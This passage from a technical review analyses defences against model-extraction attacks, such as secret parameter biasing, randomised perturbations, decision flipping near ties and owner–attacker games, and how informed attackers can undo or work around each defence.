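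The guarantee is small, however. Only customers within ε of a boundary contribute to it, and each contributes less than ε. At ε = 0.0015 it can't exceed 0.0015 radians, about a twelfth of a degree, even if every customer is near a tie. Its condition is also hard for a linear attacker to meet, because with three or more costs the points at a fixed angle from a flat boundary form a curved surface, and a linear model's boundaries are flat. If customers' features vary continuously, a linear model can come close to matching the moved boundaries but can't match them everywhere, and the theorem doesn't cover an approximate match.

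The simulations tested those attackers on a service with five options under a budget and ten customer features, which makes 50 secret numbers. The three attacks queried near ties, in random directions, or in an equal mix of the two. Without a defence, all three had a median error close to zero by 3,000 queries. At ε = 0.0015 the errors were higher, and the mixed attack's error was the lowest or nearly the lowest throughout, though each setting had only five runs. In separate tests, attackers who concentrated most on near ties were hurt most by the defence, because it alters answers there. For a given regret, moving decisions near ties raised the attacker's error more than adding random noise to the predicted costs did.

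Elmachtoub and colleagues also tested the defence on KuaiRand-1K, a public data set of 1,000 users of a short-video service. They used 800 users for training and 200 for testing, described each user by 18 features, and grouped the videos into five types. A linear model predicted each user's click rate for every type, and the service recommended a mix worth up to three full types. When regret was lowest, the attack that seeks near ties was more accurate than one that fits a single fixed batch of queries. As the defence grew stronger and regret rose, both attacks became less accurate, and the one that seeks near ties lost more accuracy. Regret was measured against the model's predicted clicks, so the test doesn't show how many real clicks the service would have lost.

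### What the truthful answers give away

All these defences protect customers by answering most queries truthfully. This does not prevent extraction of a model that has few parameters and returns numbers, because the K + 1 answers that determine a logistic model with K inputs can come from any region that the service answers truthfully. If the owner alters only the tails, where changing the probabilities does customers little harm, the attacker queries the middle. If the owner alters only the zone around the boundary, the attacker sends x = 1 and x = 2, gets 0.9526 and 0.9975, and finds a slope of 2.99 despite the rounding to four decimal places.

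The attacker can find a region where the answers are accurate without knowing the details of the defence. If the defence barely affects customers, its answers are accurate wherever customers' inputs usually lie. A uniform stretch like Grana's avoids this weakness only by altering every customer's answer.

Services that return only labels or decisions are harder to exploit, because a truthful answer far from any boundary carries little information. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that an attacker confined to one region of truthful answers can still recover P up to scale if the region contains points on enough of the boundaries. Their defence alters the answers at exactly those points, but the truthful decisions that remain on both sides of each altered zone limit the attacker's error.

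Suppose a classifier has two inputs that each run from −10 to 10, and its true boundary is the line x₁ = 0. The service flips a fair coin to choose the label whenever x₁ is between −0.125 and 0.125. Any straight boundary that agrees with the truthful labels must stay inside that strip for the whole range of x₂. Its position can be off by at most 0.125 and its tilt by at most 0.0125, so the attacker knows the ratio of the two weights almost exactly. The owner can widen the strip to hide more, but the number of customers who get a random label grows in proportion. In Elmachtoub and colleagues' setting, the same reasoning suggests that a careful attacker's error would stay roughly proportional to ε with unlimited queries.

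A large neural network is different because it has far more parameters than the truthful answers an attacker can collect in one region, and its behaviour there reveals little about its behaviour elsewhere. Kariyappa designed Adaptive Misinformation for this case. Kariyappa expects that an attacker could identify the truthful answers by their high confidence and train only on those, but would then need many more queries because few of their images would get a truthful answer. The owner could also hide the difference in confidence by adjusting both models. This argument holds only while the attacker has no good supply of realistic images.

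## What can an attacker recover who knows the defence?

Uniform scaling like Grana's changes every answer, but an attacker who knows the scaling factor can undo it with one division. What an attacker can recover therefore depends on what they know besides the answers. For a linear model, simple algebra gives the result in each case.

### Different secrets behind the same answers

In the running example the secret model is y = 3x, γ is 0.2 and λ is 1, so the service returns 3.6x + 0.6ε. With unlimited queries, an attacker learns the slope of the answers and the standard deviation of their scatter around the line (the residual spread):

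β(1 + γ) = 3.6
|βγλ| = 0.6

These two equations have three unknowns. A better statistical method wouldn't give the attacker a third equation, because the answers are normally distributed around a straight line, and the line and the spread describe such data completely. Every row of the next table satisfies both equations, so the attacker couldn't distinguish the six services by their answers.

| Secret slope β | γ | λ |
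|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.2 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3.3 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 4.2 | −0.14 | 1 |
| 4.5 | −0.2 | 0.67 |

An attacker who knows the form of the garbling function but neither constant can rule out only two values of the slope β. It can't be 0, because the answers vary with x, and it can't be 3.6, because γ would then be 0 and the answers wouldn't scatter. Every other value remains possible, including negative ones. Econometricians would say β is not identified, meaning that this attacker couldn't determine it even with unlimited data.

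An attacker who knows that γ = 0.2 gets β = 3.6/1.2 = 3 exactly, whatever λ is. The attack takes no more effort than one on a service that adds ordinary noise to its answers.

Between these extremes, the attacker may know only that γ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The secret slope is then between 3.6/1.2 = 3.0 and 3.6/0.8 = 4.5. Further queries make the estimate of 3.6 more precise but don't narrow this interval. The guess with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 3.75, which is off by at most 0.75, whereas 3.6 could be off by 0.9. Here the midpoint does slightly worse than 3.6 because the true slope is 3.0, the lower end of the interval.

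An attacker can work out such a range by assuming that the service must stay accurate enough to keep its customers. If the defence stretches inputs around their average and adds no noise, the prediction error is γ² times the variance of the undefended answers. An attacker who believes that customers would leave once the error passed 4% of that variance can infer that γ lies within ±0.2. Adding noise narrows this range, because the noise uses up part of the error that customers will tolerate.

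An attacker who knows other facts about the model can sometimes recover γ directly. Wang and colleagues call such knowledge side information, and their examples include knowing that the secret function always rises with its input and having data from another source. Suppose the secret model is 3x up to x = 2 and flat beyond that, and the attacker knows where the flat part starts. With γ = 0.2 and no noise, the served answers stop rising at x = 1.67. The attacker divides 2 by 1.67 to get the stretch factor 1 + γ = 1.2.

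Wang and colleagues' privacy level measures how well a defence holds up against the best permitted attack. If attackers may fit a line and divide by 1.2, the privacy level of a garbling function with γ fixed at 0.2 falls to zero as queries accumulate. Adding a constant to every answer fails in the same way, since an attacker can subtract it. Their result that no defence achieves a better rate than adding a constant applies only to attackers who use nearest neighbours. For lasting protection, the owner needs a γ that the attacker can't know, such as one chosen at random.

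### How the spread gives away the bias

Grana's Proposition 3 concerns an attacker who knows λ but not γ. The fitted slope converges to β + βγ, which is the secret slope plus the bias. The residual spread converges to the size of βγλ. Dividing the spread by λ gives the size of the bias, and subtracting that from the slope gives

β = slope − spread/λ = 3.6 − 0.6/1 = 3.0.

This works because the garbling function multiplies the stretch and the noise by the same γ, so the noise is always proportional to the bias. The attacker needs few queries. With random queries of variance 1, the recovered slope has a standard error of about 0.07 after 100 queries and 0.007 after 10,000.

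The proposition as worded gives β as the slope minus the spread, omitting the division by λ that appears in the last line of the proof. The two formulas agree only when λ = 1. If the owner had set λ = 2, the service would return 3.6x + 1.2ε, and the formula as worded would give 2.4. The proposition also defines the residual variance as the sum of the squared residuals, which grows with every query, but the proof needs their average. After 10,000 queries, the square root of the sum would be about 60 instead of 0.6.

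A more serious gap is that the proof relies on the unstated assumption that βγ is positive, while the spread gives only the size of the bias and not its direction. If βγ is negative, the secret slope is 3.6 + 0.6 = 4.2, with γ ≈ −0.14. An attacker who knows only λ therefore has two candidates, 3.0 and 4.2. Knowing that γ lies within ±0.2 doesn't rule out either one, since both values of γ fall inside that range. An attacker who knows that the owner stretches inputs rather than shrinking them can conclude that β = 3.0.

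Even rough knowledge of λ helps an attacker narrow down the slope. An attacker who knows only that λ is at most 1 can infer that the bias is at least 0.6, which rules out every slope between 3.0 and 4.2. Adding the ±0.2 limit on γ leaves only 3.0 and the range from 4.2 to 4.5.

### Should the owner add noise at all?

Grana's argument that noise makes the service harder to copy holds only until the attacker averages the noise away. Grana also argued that noise gives a strategic attacker more to guess.

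The attacker is one equation short of finding β with or without noise. Without noise, there is one equation, β(1 + γ) = 3.6, and two unknowns. Noise adds one unknown and one equation, so the possible slopes form the same kind of range. But with noise, anything the attacker learns about λ also narrows the range for β. When λ = 0, the answers have no scatter and contain no information about γ.

Using only a little noise doesn't avoid the problem. With λ = 0.01 the scatter shrinks to 0.006, and an attacker who knows λ divides 0.006 by 0.01 and gets 0.6 again. The number of queries needed to measure the scatter to within, say, 1% of its value doesn't depend on how large it is, as long as the service reports enough decimal places.

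Grana's remedy, in a footnote, is to add a second, independent random number to the output, with standard deviation λ₂. The residual variance becomes

(βγλ)² + λ₂²,

so an attacker who knows λ can't tell how much of the scatter comes from the garbling. Grana writes that β stays hidden as long as the attacker doesn't know any two of β, γ, λ and λ₂. That is too generous to the defence, because γ alone is enough to recover β from the slope.

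An attacker who knows only λ can still bound the bias, because the garbling noise can't exceed the total scatter. If λ₂ = 0.6 in the running example, the residual spread is 0.85, and the secret slope must lie between about 2.75 and 4.45. The remedy leaves the attacker with an interval instead of two candidates, but it raises the customers' prediction error from 0.72 to 1.08.

An owner who wants noise could get the same secrecy with less prediction error by setting λ = 0 and adding noise of a fixed size to the output. With a standard deviation of 0.6, customers would receive 3.6x + 0.6ε, as in the running example, and the prediction error would be the original 0.72. But because the owner chose the 0.6 without reference to γ, an attacker who learned it would know nothing more about the bias.

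### One strength for all the weights, or one for each

If the owner of a model with several inputs stretches every input by the same γ, the attacker recovers the exact ratios between the weights and is missing only their overall scale.

A small amount of outside data can supply that number. Suppose the model has 20 uncorrelated inputs of equal importance, and the attacker has 100 records of real outcomes, where chance and the inputs each account for half the variation. A regression on those records alone gives weights that are typically wrong by about half their size. If the attacker gets the ratios between the weights from the service and uses the records only to estimate the scale, all 20 weights are within about 10%. Reaching that precision without the service would take around 2,000 records. With a single input, the service's answers would add nothing, because the attacker would only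 need to learn the scale.

This method recovers the scale of the real relationship, which is close to the scale of the owner's model if that model is good. If it isn't, a firm that wants to know what an advertisement is worth would prefer the real scale.

With a separate γᵢ for each input, the ratios are wrong too, and the outside data would have to correct each weight individually. In the example, the attacker's 100 records are too few for that. If every γᵢ lies within ±0.2, though, each extracted weight is still within 20% of the truth, much closer than the attacker could get with the records alone.

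Separate strengths also weaken Proposition 3, because the attacker has several biases to find but still only one residual spread. Take the earlier model with two weights of 1.5, where the owner stretches one input by a fifth and shrinks the other by a fifth, and the attacker's estimates settle at 1.8 and 1.2. If λ = 1 and the service draws noise separately for each input, the spread is 0.42. An attacker who knows λ can conclude that the true pair of weights lies on a circle of radius 0.42 around (1.8, 1.2), but not where. If the service uses one draw for both inputs, the noise cancels, and the attacker learns that the two biases add up to zero. The true weights must then sum to 3.0, but either could be the larger.

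With a shared γ, an attacker with the same knowledge of λ can recover all the weights at once, apart from the ambiguity about the sign. Separate strengths are therefore harder to undo, and they can also reduce customers' accuracy less when inputs are correlated, so there is little reason to use a single strength in a linear service.

### Correcting a known error in other fields

Epidemiologists routinely make the same kind of correction as an attacker who knows γ. In a study of diet and disease, researchers want the effect of what people eat but have only what people report eating. Random errors in the reports flatten the estimated relationship. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, describe the usual remedy, regression calibration, which for a single exposure amounts to dividing the naive estimate by the factor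 that flattened it. *Testing gene–environment interactions in the presence of confounders and mismeasured environmental exposures* gives the factor as

Var(X)/(Var(X) + error variance),

where X is the true exposure. When the errors vary as much as the true exposure does, the factor is one half, and dividing by it undoes the halving of the slope, just as dividing 3.6 by 1.2 undoes the stretch.

The hard part is finding the factor. When the errors are purely random, researchers can estimate it by measuring the same people twice. Some errors are systematic, as when people who eat a lot consistently under-report their intake. Keogh and White point out that repeated measurements can't reveal the size of such an error, because it recurs each time. An attacker faces the same problem with a service that distorts its answers, since repeating queries reveals the random variation in the answers but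 not the systematic scaling.

To correct for systematic errors, researchers need a better measurement for a subsample. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* says that some participants' diets must also be recorded with a reference instrument, which may itself be imperfect. The attacker's 100 outside records serve the same purpose. When there is no reference, Keogh and White suggest a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers repeat the correction for a range of plausible errors. The interval from 3.0 to 4.5 is a sensitivity analysis for γ.

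Correcting the bias usually makes the estimate vary more from sample to sample, as *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* notes, because the correction divides by a number below one. If the owner shrinks inputs by a fifth, the corrected slope's standard error is a quarter larger than the uncorrected slope's. Stretching inputs by a fifth instead makes it a sixth smaller, so the informed attacker gains precision as well as accuracy.

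Curved relationships are harder to correct. *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration* tested several methods on simulated data with assumed amounts of ordinary error and Berkson error, the kind in Grana's garbling. For the linear part of the relationship, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. For the curvature, intervals from ordinary regression calibration generally missed the true value too often, especially when the Berkson error was large, though an extended version did better. An attacker who knows the error process can therefore correct for it when the service is linear, but may not be able to when it is strongly non-linear.

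### Informed attackers against neural networks

No comparable algebra exists for large neural networks, and Zhao and colleagues list the lack of theory about the limits of extraction among the field's unsolved problems. The evidence comes from experiments, most of which measure the accuracy of the attacker's copy, not its parameters. When Oliynyk and colleagues tested Grana's defence on image classifiers, most copies lost almost no accuracy, even though the attackers did not adjust for the garbling.

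*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) assumes much more capable attackers, who know the perturbation in enough detail to reproduce it and can repeat queries without limit. These attackers first try to estimate the undefended model's answers, then train a copy on the estimates. The table shows the copy's accuracy, in per cent, when the target is a classifier of 200 bird species with an accuracy of 82%.

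| Defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker trains a model to reverse it | Best of all attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 58 | 61 | 71 |
| Prediction Poisoning | 50 | 61 | 71 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 52 | 39 | 72 |
| ModelGuard, version without grouping | 32 | 23 | 68 |
| Rounding to one decimal | 63 | 46 | 66 |
| ModelGuard, version with grouping | 53 | 46 | 56 |
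| Top class only | 49 | 49 | 53 |

Three of the earlier defences gave no protection against the best attack. But that attack usually relied on candidate answers sampled from near the true ones, which a real attacker wouldn't have, so the last column is closer to a worst case than to a likely outcome. Results are more mixed in the middle column, where the attacker has no such help. Trying to reverse the defence improved the attack against Prediction Poisoning but made it worse against Adaptive Misinformation.

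The defences that held up replace many answers with the same one. ModelGuard's grouping version returns a stored answer that has the same top class and lies within a set distance of the true one. An attacker who knows the whole procedure can't tell which of the nearby answers was the original. Tang and colleagues prove that the average error of any recovery method has a lower bound, which rises with the attacker's remaining uncertainty after seeing the altered answers. This does little to protect a linear model, because the attacker can combine answers, as in the earlier example of 3x rounded to whole numbers.

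Grouping also protected some classifiers much better than others. It cut the best copy's accuracy by about 16 points for the bird classifier but by only 2.5 points for a classifier of ten everyday categories, where the top class alone is enough to train a good copy.

Later evaluations mostly agree that a fixed, public rule offers little protection. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) studied attackers who read a chip's power consumption. It applied Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic convention that a system should stay secure even when everything except the key is public. Once attackers retrained with the perturbation in mind, all five types of attack model regained accuracy at the strongest setting, and one rose from 45.5% to 56.5%. The paper classes a deterministic perturbation with a public rule as obfuscation and suggests drawing a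 fresh secret pattern each time.

Attackers who can repeat a query can average out fresh random noise, so Tang and colleagues leave random perturbations out of their analysis. The number of repetitions needed depends on the model. *ADAGE* (2025) tested a noise defence for graph neural networks against attackers who knew about the noise. Repeating each query up to 200 times didn't defeat the defence, but the copies improved at 1,000 repetitions. The paper argues that so many queries would make stealing the model financially pointless.

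The defence in *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) is meant to avoid both problems. It always returns the correct top class and uses a small hidden model to distort the remaining probabilities. The same input always gets the same distortion, so repeating a query doesn't help the attacker. On images in 100 categories, a copy trained on the distorted probabilities was 30% accurate, compared with 47% without a defence, and the service's own accuracy didn't change.

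An attacker who knows about the defence can ignore the probabilities and train only on the top classes. A copy trained this way was also 47% accurate. On this data set the probabilities had added almost nothing to the top classes even without the defence, so the informed attacker loses almost nothing. Ullah and Khojasteh still count the result as a success, because the defended probabilities harm a copy rather than help it.

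To hurt an attacker who trains only on top classes, the service has to get some of those classes wrong. When Ullah and Khojasteh lifted the limit on distortion for one input in ten, the service lost 6.4 points of accuracy. The accuracy of the copy trained on probabilities fell to 26%, but that of the copy trained on top classes fell only to 38.5%. An attacker who picks the better method loses about 1.35 points for each point the service loses, or about 0.8 when the owner lifts the limit for most inputs. On a dataset with ten classes, the rate stayed close to one for one, which is the rate Xian and colleagues derived for labels chosen by coin flip.

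The hidden model in this defence has the same role as γ in Grana's. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that an attacker would have to reconstruct the hidden model's influence from the answers alone before subtracting it, and they leave whether this is possible to future work.

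## How should a defender choose a secret perturbation against an attacker who reasons about it?

A fixed stretch protects a slope only until the attacker learns the size of the stretch. Grana saw this and made two suggestions, but developed neither. First, the defender would probably randomise the bias D, or the garbling strength γ and the noise scale λ, so that the attacker can't tell how much to correct. Second, an attacker who knows that the estimate might be badly wrong may be deterred from stealing it.

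Both suggestions depend on the uncertainty that remains once the attacker has thought the defence through.

### A coin toss between two stretches

In this reference's own example, the owner tosses a fair coin once to set γ to +0.2 or −0.2, then keeps it fixed. There is no noise (λ = 0). The attacker knows all this except the result of the toss, and sees a slope of 3.6. The secret slope is then either 3.6/1.2 = 3.0 or 3.6/0.8 = 4.5.

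The probability of each candidate depends on the attacker's prior belief about β. If that belief is proportional to 1/β, a slope between 1 and 2 is as plausible as one between 2 and 4. The two candidates are then equally likely, and their midpoint, 3.75, is the guess with the smallest expected squared error.

| Attacker who sees a slope of 3.6 | Guess | Error if the secret is 3.0 | Error if the secret is 4.5 |
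|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the slope at face value | 3.6 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Knows the rule but not the draw | 3.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Knows the draw | 3.0 or 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing the rule barely helps the attacker here, lowering the expected squared error from the naive attacker's 0.585 to 0.5625. A different prior changes the odds but not this conclusion. If every slope is equally plausible beforehand, 4.5 has a 60% probability, because shrinking packs the possible slopes closer together and more of them land near 3.6. The best guess is then 3.9.

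In the running example, where β = 3 and the inputs have variance 1, the prediction error is 0.36 for either outcome of the coin flip. If the coin gives −0.2, the attacker sees 2.4, guesses 2.5 and is off by 0.5 instead of 0.75.

The owner should draw γ from a distribution centred on zero. If the owner picked γ = 0.2 or γ = 0.4 with equal chance, the average prediction error would be 0.9, and a reasoning attacker would still come within 0.25 of the secret slope, because most of the stretch is predictable. Picking +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance gives a prediction error of only 0.09 and leaves the same attacker off by about 0.3.

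### Should the owner randomise the noise as well?

The game works only if λ is 0 or secret. When λ = 1, the scatter of the answers around the fitted line is 0.6 if the secret slope is 3.0 and 0.9 if it is 4.5, so an attacker who knows that λ = 1 can infer the coin toss from the scatter. Grana therefore proposed randomising λ too.

Drawing the perturbation λ at random only partly hides the slope. Suppose the owner draws λ uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the attacker initially considers slopes of 3.0 and 4.5 equally likely. A measured scatter of 0.6 could come from a slope of 3.0 with λ = 1 or a slope of 4.5 with λ = 0.67, but it shifts the odds to 60:40 in favour of 3.0. If the slope is 3.0 and the owner draws a λ below 0.75, which happens a quarter of the time, the scatter is too small for a slope of 4.5, so the attacker can tell that the slope is 3.0. Leaving λ at zero avoids this leak.

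### The most that a secret can protect

An attacker can always ignore the defence and use the least-squares slope as the estimate. If the attacker's queries resemble the customers', the squared error of that estimate is at most σ²/Var x, by the floor on accuracy loss derived earlier. An attacker who reasons about the defence and has correct beliefs does at least as well on average, so no secret perturbation can raise this attacker's expected squared error above the expected prediction error divided by Var x.

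The coin toss comes close to this limit. Given a slope of 3.6, the expected prediction error is 0.585, the average of 0.36 and 0.81, and the attacker's remaining error is 0.5625.

A coin toss, though, leaves only two candidates for the slope, 3.0 and 4.5. If an attacker has an outside estimate with a standard error of 0.3, the candidates are five standard errors apart, so the attacker can pick the right one almost every time. The attacker then knows the slope exactly, which the outside data could never have shown. Drawing the bias itself from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.6 prevents this and has the same expected prediction error of 0.36. The same attacker's typical error would then be 0.27, hardly better than the 0.30 from the outside data alone. A bias drawn this way can also hide whether an input matters at all, which a stretch can't do.

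An owner who knows roughly what outsiders believe can reach the limit exactly. Suppose they think the slope is about 3.5, give or take a standard deviation of 1, with normally distributed beliefs, and the owner will accept an expected prediction error of 0.36. The owner draws one standard normal number z and serves the slope

s = 3.5 + 0.64(β − 3.5) + 0.48z.

The factor 0.64 is 1 − 0.36, and 0.48² is 0.36 × 0.64. Averaged over the outsiders' beliefs, the squared gap between s and β is 0.36. Given s, the best estimate of β is s itself, with an expected squared error of 0.36. Because of the limit above, the owner can't cause a larger expected error for an attacker who uses this estimate. Neither side gains by changing its strategy, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

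If the owner added 0.6z to the true slope, the attacker could shrink the result towards 3.5 and reduce the expected squared error to 0.26. The first rule does that shrinking in advance, so the attacker has no correction left to make. But the rule solves only the smallest version of the game, with one weight, known beliefs and a fixed accuracy budget.

### How long the secret must last

Redrawing γ for every query removes the protection. With the coin toss, an attacker who repeats the query x = 1 gets 3.6 on some answers and 2.4 on others. Seeing both takes three queries on average, and their midpoint is exactly 3. With a continuous draw of the same variance, the attacker has to average the answers, and 3,600 repeats reduce the error to about 0.01. Honest customers still face a prediction error of 0.36. If the redrawn γ averages 0.2 instead of zero, the attacker's slope estimate converges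 to 3.6, but an attacker who knows the rule can divide by 1.2 to recover 3.

Independent noise on the answers fails in the same way. A single permanent draw is the extreme case of the correlated noise that Wang and colleagues studied, because its correlation between answers never fades. The defence of Elmachtoub and colleagues follows the same principle, since the service sets up a store of random choices once for each deployed model and keeps it across all queries.

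An owner might give each customer a separate draw. This protects against an attacker with one account, but an attacker with several can compare them. With the coin toss, two accounts get different slopes half the time, and the pair 3.6 and 2.4 reveals the secret. The chance that all of an attacker's accounts got the same draw is 6% with five accounts and 0.2% with ten. With a normal bias of standard deviation 0.6, averaging over 100 accounts leaves a typical error of 0.06. Averaging over 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic reported for the campaigns against Claude, reduces the error to 0.004. Separate draws make sense only where opening a second account is hard, for example because the service checks the identity of every business it sells to.

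A monthly draw shared by everyone is better against pooled accounts, since an attacker with a thousand accounts learns no more in a month than an attacker with one. But a patient attacker collects a new draw each month. Under the coin toss, an attacker who queries for six months has a 3% chance of not finding the slope, and with the normal bias, a year of monthly draws reduces the typical error from 0.6 to 0.17. Honest customers would also notice that the predicted risk for the same mortgage applicant had changed on the first of the month.

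Changing γ after a leak doesn't help either, because the parameter it protects, β, stays the same. Once an attacker has used the leaked γ to work out that β = 3, a new γ is useless until the model itself changes.

Retraining seems a good time for a new draw only if it changes the slope by much more than the draw does. If retraining takes the true slope from 3.0 to 3.1 and the new draw changes the perturbation from +20% to −20%, the served slope falls from 3.6 to 2.48. An attacker who knows that the owner's model rarely changes by a third will recognise the change of sign. The safest schedule is therefore one draw, shared by all customers and kept for as long as the model's weights stay roughly the same.

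### Does the threat of a large error deter theft?

Whether the threat of a large bias deters an attacker, as Grana suggests, depends on what the attacker wants the estimate for. Suppose a firm deciding whether to buy an advertisement has narrowed the advertisement's effect to either 3.0 or 4.5. If the advertisement pays for itself only when the effect is above 4, the firm still doesn't know whether to buy it. But if any effect above 2.5 is enough, the firm can buy it without knowing which value is right.

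Theft is also cheap: without noise, two queries are enough to find the served slope, and they would have cost a tenth of a cent at Google's 2016 minimum price. A firm risking so little will try it if there is any chance that the answer will be useful. The prospect of an inaccurate estimate deters an attacker only if the attack is expensive or carries some other risk.

An owner could try to deter attackers without harming customers by announcing that γ could be ±0.2 and then serving the true model, but a reasoning attacker will expect this and give some weight to γ = 0. Once the attacker correctly estimates how often the owner bluffs, the limit on what a secret can protect applies to the bluff too. Perturbing the model with a probability of one in ten cuts both the expected prediction error and the maximum squared error that the attacker can be left with to a tenth, so the owner still has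 to give up accuracy to deter attackers with bias.

Legal or contractual penalties can deter model extraction without making the service less accurate. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, analyse a company whose rival trains a cheaper model on its answers. The chance of detection rises with the number of tokens (pieces of text) the rival buys, and a rival who is caught pays a penalty and must leave the market. They prove that if the risk of detection also accelerates in a suitable way, some finite penalty stops distillation. The drawback is that, without a competitor, the company can charge monopoly prices.

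The size of the penalty depends on how likely the company is to catch a very small attack. In the case that Sen and colleagues solve explicitly, full deterrence requires a penalty of at least M·p₁/d(1), where M is the size of the market, p₁ is the company's price and d(1) is the chance of detecting a rival who buys a single token. If that chance is one in a thousand, the penalty must be at least a thousand times M·p₁. Copying a language model takes an enormous number of queries, which makes detection possible, although Sen and colleagues note that attackers spread the queries over thousands of accounts and adapt to safeguards. Extracting a linear model takes only K + 1 queries that look like anyone else's, so penalties are least practical for the models on which parameter bias works best. When detection is impossible, Sen and colleagues suggest that the company undercut the rival with a smaller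 model of its own, but they don't consider altering the answers.

### Published games between owner and attacker

Grana called for a full game in which the defender chooses the garbling function, and the attacker forms rational beliefs about it and picks the best estimation strategy given those beliefs. Several papers set up part of such a game, including the earlier work of Xian, Wang, Elmachtoub and their colleagues, and *BODAME* (Bilevel Optimization for Defense Against Model Extraction), a defence by Mori, Nitanda and Takeda (2021).

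| Formulation | Order of moves | What the attacker knows about the defence | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | Attacker's queries, then the defence, then the copy | The list of possible defences | The copy's predictions |
| Mori and colleagues | Defence, then the copy | Nothing; fits the answers at face value | The copy's predictions |
| Elmachtoub and colleagues | Defence, then queries and copy | Nothing, in the attacks analysed | The direction of the predicted costs |
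| Wang and colleagues | Defence, then the best attack on it | The rule, but not its random draws | The copy's predictions |

Xian and colleagues treat the contest between attacker and owner as a min-max problem. The attacker chooses queries to minimise the copy's eventual error, the owner then chooses the defence that maximises it, and the attacker fits a copy to the altered answers. To make this solvable, they give the owner a fixed set of defences and let it put a weight on each. The weights resemble a randomised strategy, but an owner who chooses after seeing the queries has no reason to be unpredictable. For any set of queries, the owner's score is a weighted average of the scores of the individual defences, so the best single defence does at least as well as any mixture.

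In one of their tests, the defender could choose from 48 sine-wave distortions of a linear classifier, and the attacker had 200 queries. As the optimisation ran, queries that started in regions with flipped labels moved to regions with truthful ones, so the attacker learned to avoid the defence. Their algorithm is guaranteed only to pass close to a stationary point, where small changes to the queries no longer help, and such a point need not be an equilibrium. The closest their paper comes to a persistent secret is the coin-flip region described earlier, where the attacker has to guess between two models that fit the answers equally well.

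BODAME reverses the order. The owner deploys a substitute model chosen to make a copy trained on its answers as wrong as possible, while staying within an average error ε of the true model on customers' inputs. This is a bilevel problem because the attacker's fitting problem sits inside the owner's. To solve it, the owner has to know the attacker's loss function, settings and queries, and also the starting weights and update rule if the attacker trains by gradient descent. Mori and colleagues admit that these assumptions are stronger than those of earlier defences, and justify them as a way of exploring the limits of defence.

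They prove that the copy's error can't exceed ε if the attacker's inputs cover the same region as the customers' and the attacker can fit any model that the owner might deploy, because the attacker then reproduces the substitute, which is within ε of the truth. They also prove that the error has no limit if the two sets of inputs don't overlap, because the owner can answer the attacker's queries with anything. Their experiments fit these results. When customers sent images of the digits 0, 1 and 2 and the attacker sent 7, 8 and 9, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while the service's own accuracy fell only from 99.05% to 98.47%.

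An attacker who knew about BODAME would not send 7, 8 and 9. If they instead sent inputs like the customers', the first result would apply and the copy's error would drop to ε or less. The substitute involves no randomness, so the defence depends on the attacker not anticipating it.

Elmachtoub and colleagues describe their setting as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Here the model owner commits to a rule for altering decisions, and the attacker then chooses queries and a learning method. This order of moves is right for a published defence, but they measure security only against specified attacks, not against the attacker's best response.

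Wang and colleagues' privacy level accounts for the attacker's best response. They define the best defence as the one with the highest privacy level for a given loss of accuracy, which suits a secret γ well. By that measure, the coin toss beats any fixed stretch. If the attacker knows only that the secret slope is at most 3, a served slope of 2.4 could come from a secret slope of 2 or 3. The attacker's worst-case expected squared error is therefore at least 0.125 even with unlimited queries, compared with zero when γ is known. But Wang and colleagues assess particular defences one at a time, score the copy by its predictions, and do not solve for an equilibrium.

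Later papers still focus on copies of large models. *MISLEADER* also uses a bilevel objective, and serves predictions from an ensemble of differently built models distilled from the original, whose variation hampers copying. *Let Them Steal* (2026) defines a "Knowledge Extraction Game" for language models, based on the security games of cryptography, in which an adversary tries to build a copy with a fixed number of queries. A defender who can't block queries can still win by influencing what each one reveals. The game yields a bound on the adversary's advantage but not a best strategy for each side. No paper published by early October 2026 appears to solve the game Grana described, in which the two sides compete over bias in the parameters.

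## Does parameter bias stop an attacker who only wants the predictions?

A secret perturbation can keep an attacker's estimate of the slope wrong, but a rival who wants to sell the same predictions needs only a copy whose answers are close to the undefended model's. Grana describes input garbling as replacing the true model M with another model, M″, and aims to keep their outputs as close as possible. An attacker who copies M″ therefore gets predictions nearly as good as M's.

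### A ceiling on the copy's error

Suppose an attacker learns m(x), the average answer that the service gives at input x, for every input that customers send. At each x, the expected squared error of a served answer splits into two parts:

E[(served answer − f(x))²] = (m(x) − f(x))² + variance of the answers at x.

The left side averages σ² over customers' inputs. A copy that returns m(x) has only the first error on the right, so its squared error is σ² minus the average variance, and therefore at most σ².

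In the running example the service returns 3.6x + 0.6ε, and the average answer is 3.6x. A copy that learns this average has a squared error of 0.36, half the service's 0.72. When fitted by least squares to random queries, the copy is more accurate than the service on average after five queries. An honest customer could get the same improvement by repeating each question and averaging the answers, but would have to pay for every repeat.

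If the owner sets λ = 0, the answers have no variance, and the copy and the service both have an error of 0.36. Drawing a secret γ once and keeping it for the life of the model doesn't change this, because the served function is then fixed and a copy of it has the same error as the service.

The decomposition used to derive the lower bound on accuracy lost to bias gives the same limit for linear models. A least-squares copy reproduces the average perturbation a and the weight biases b but averages out the rest of the perturbation, so its error is a² + bᵀΣb.

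A bias with little effect on customers therefore has just as little effect on an imitator. In the model with two strongly correlated inputs, biases of opposite sign give customers' predictions a squared error of only 0.018, or 0.2% of the variance of the true answers. The imitator's copy has the same squared error. This limit on the imitator's error also fits the small effect Oliynyk and colleagues found when they tested Grana's defence on image classifiers.

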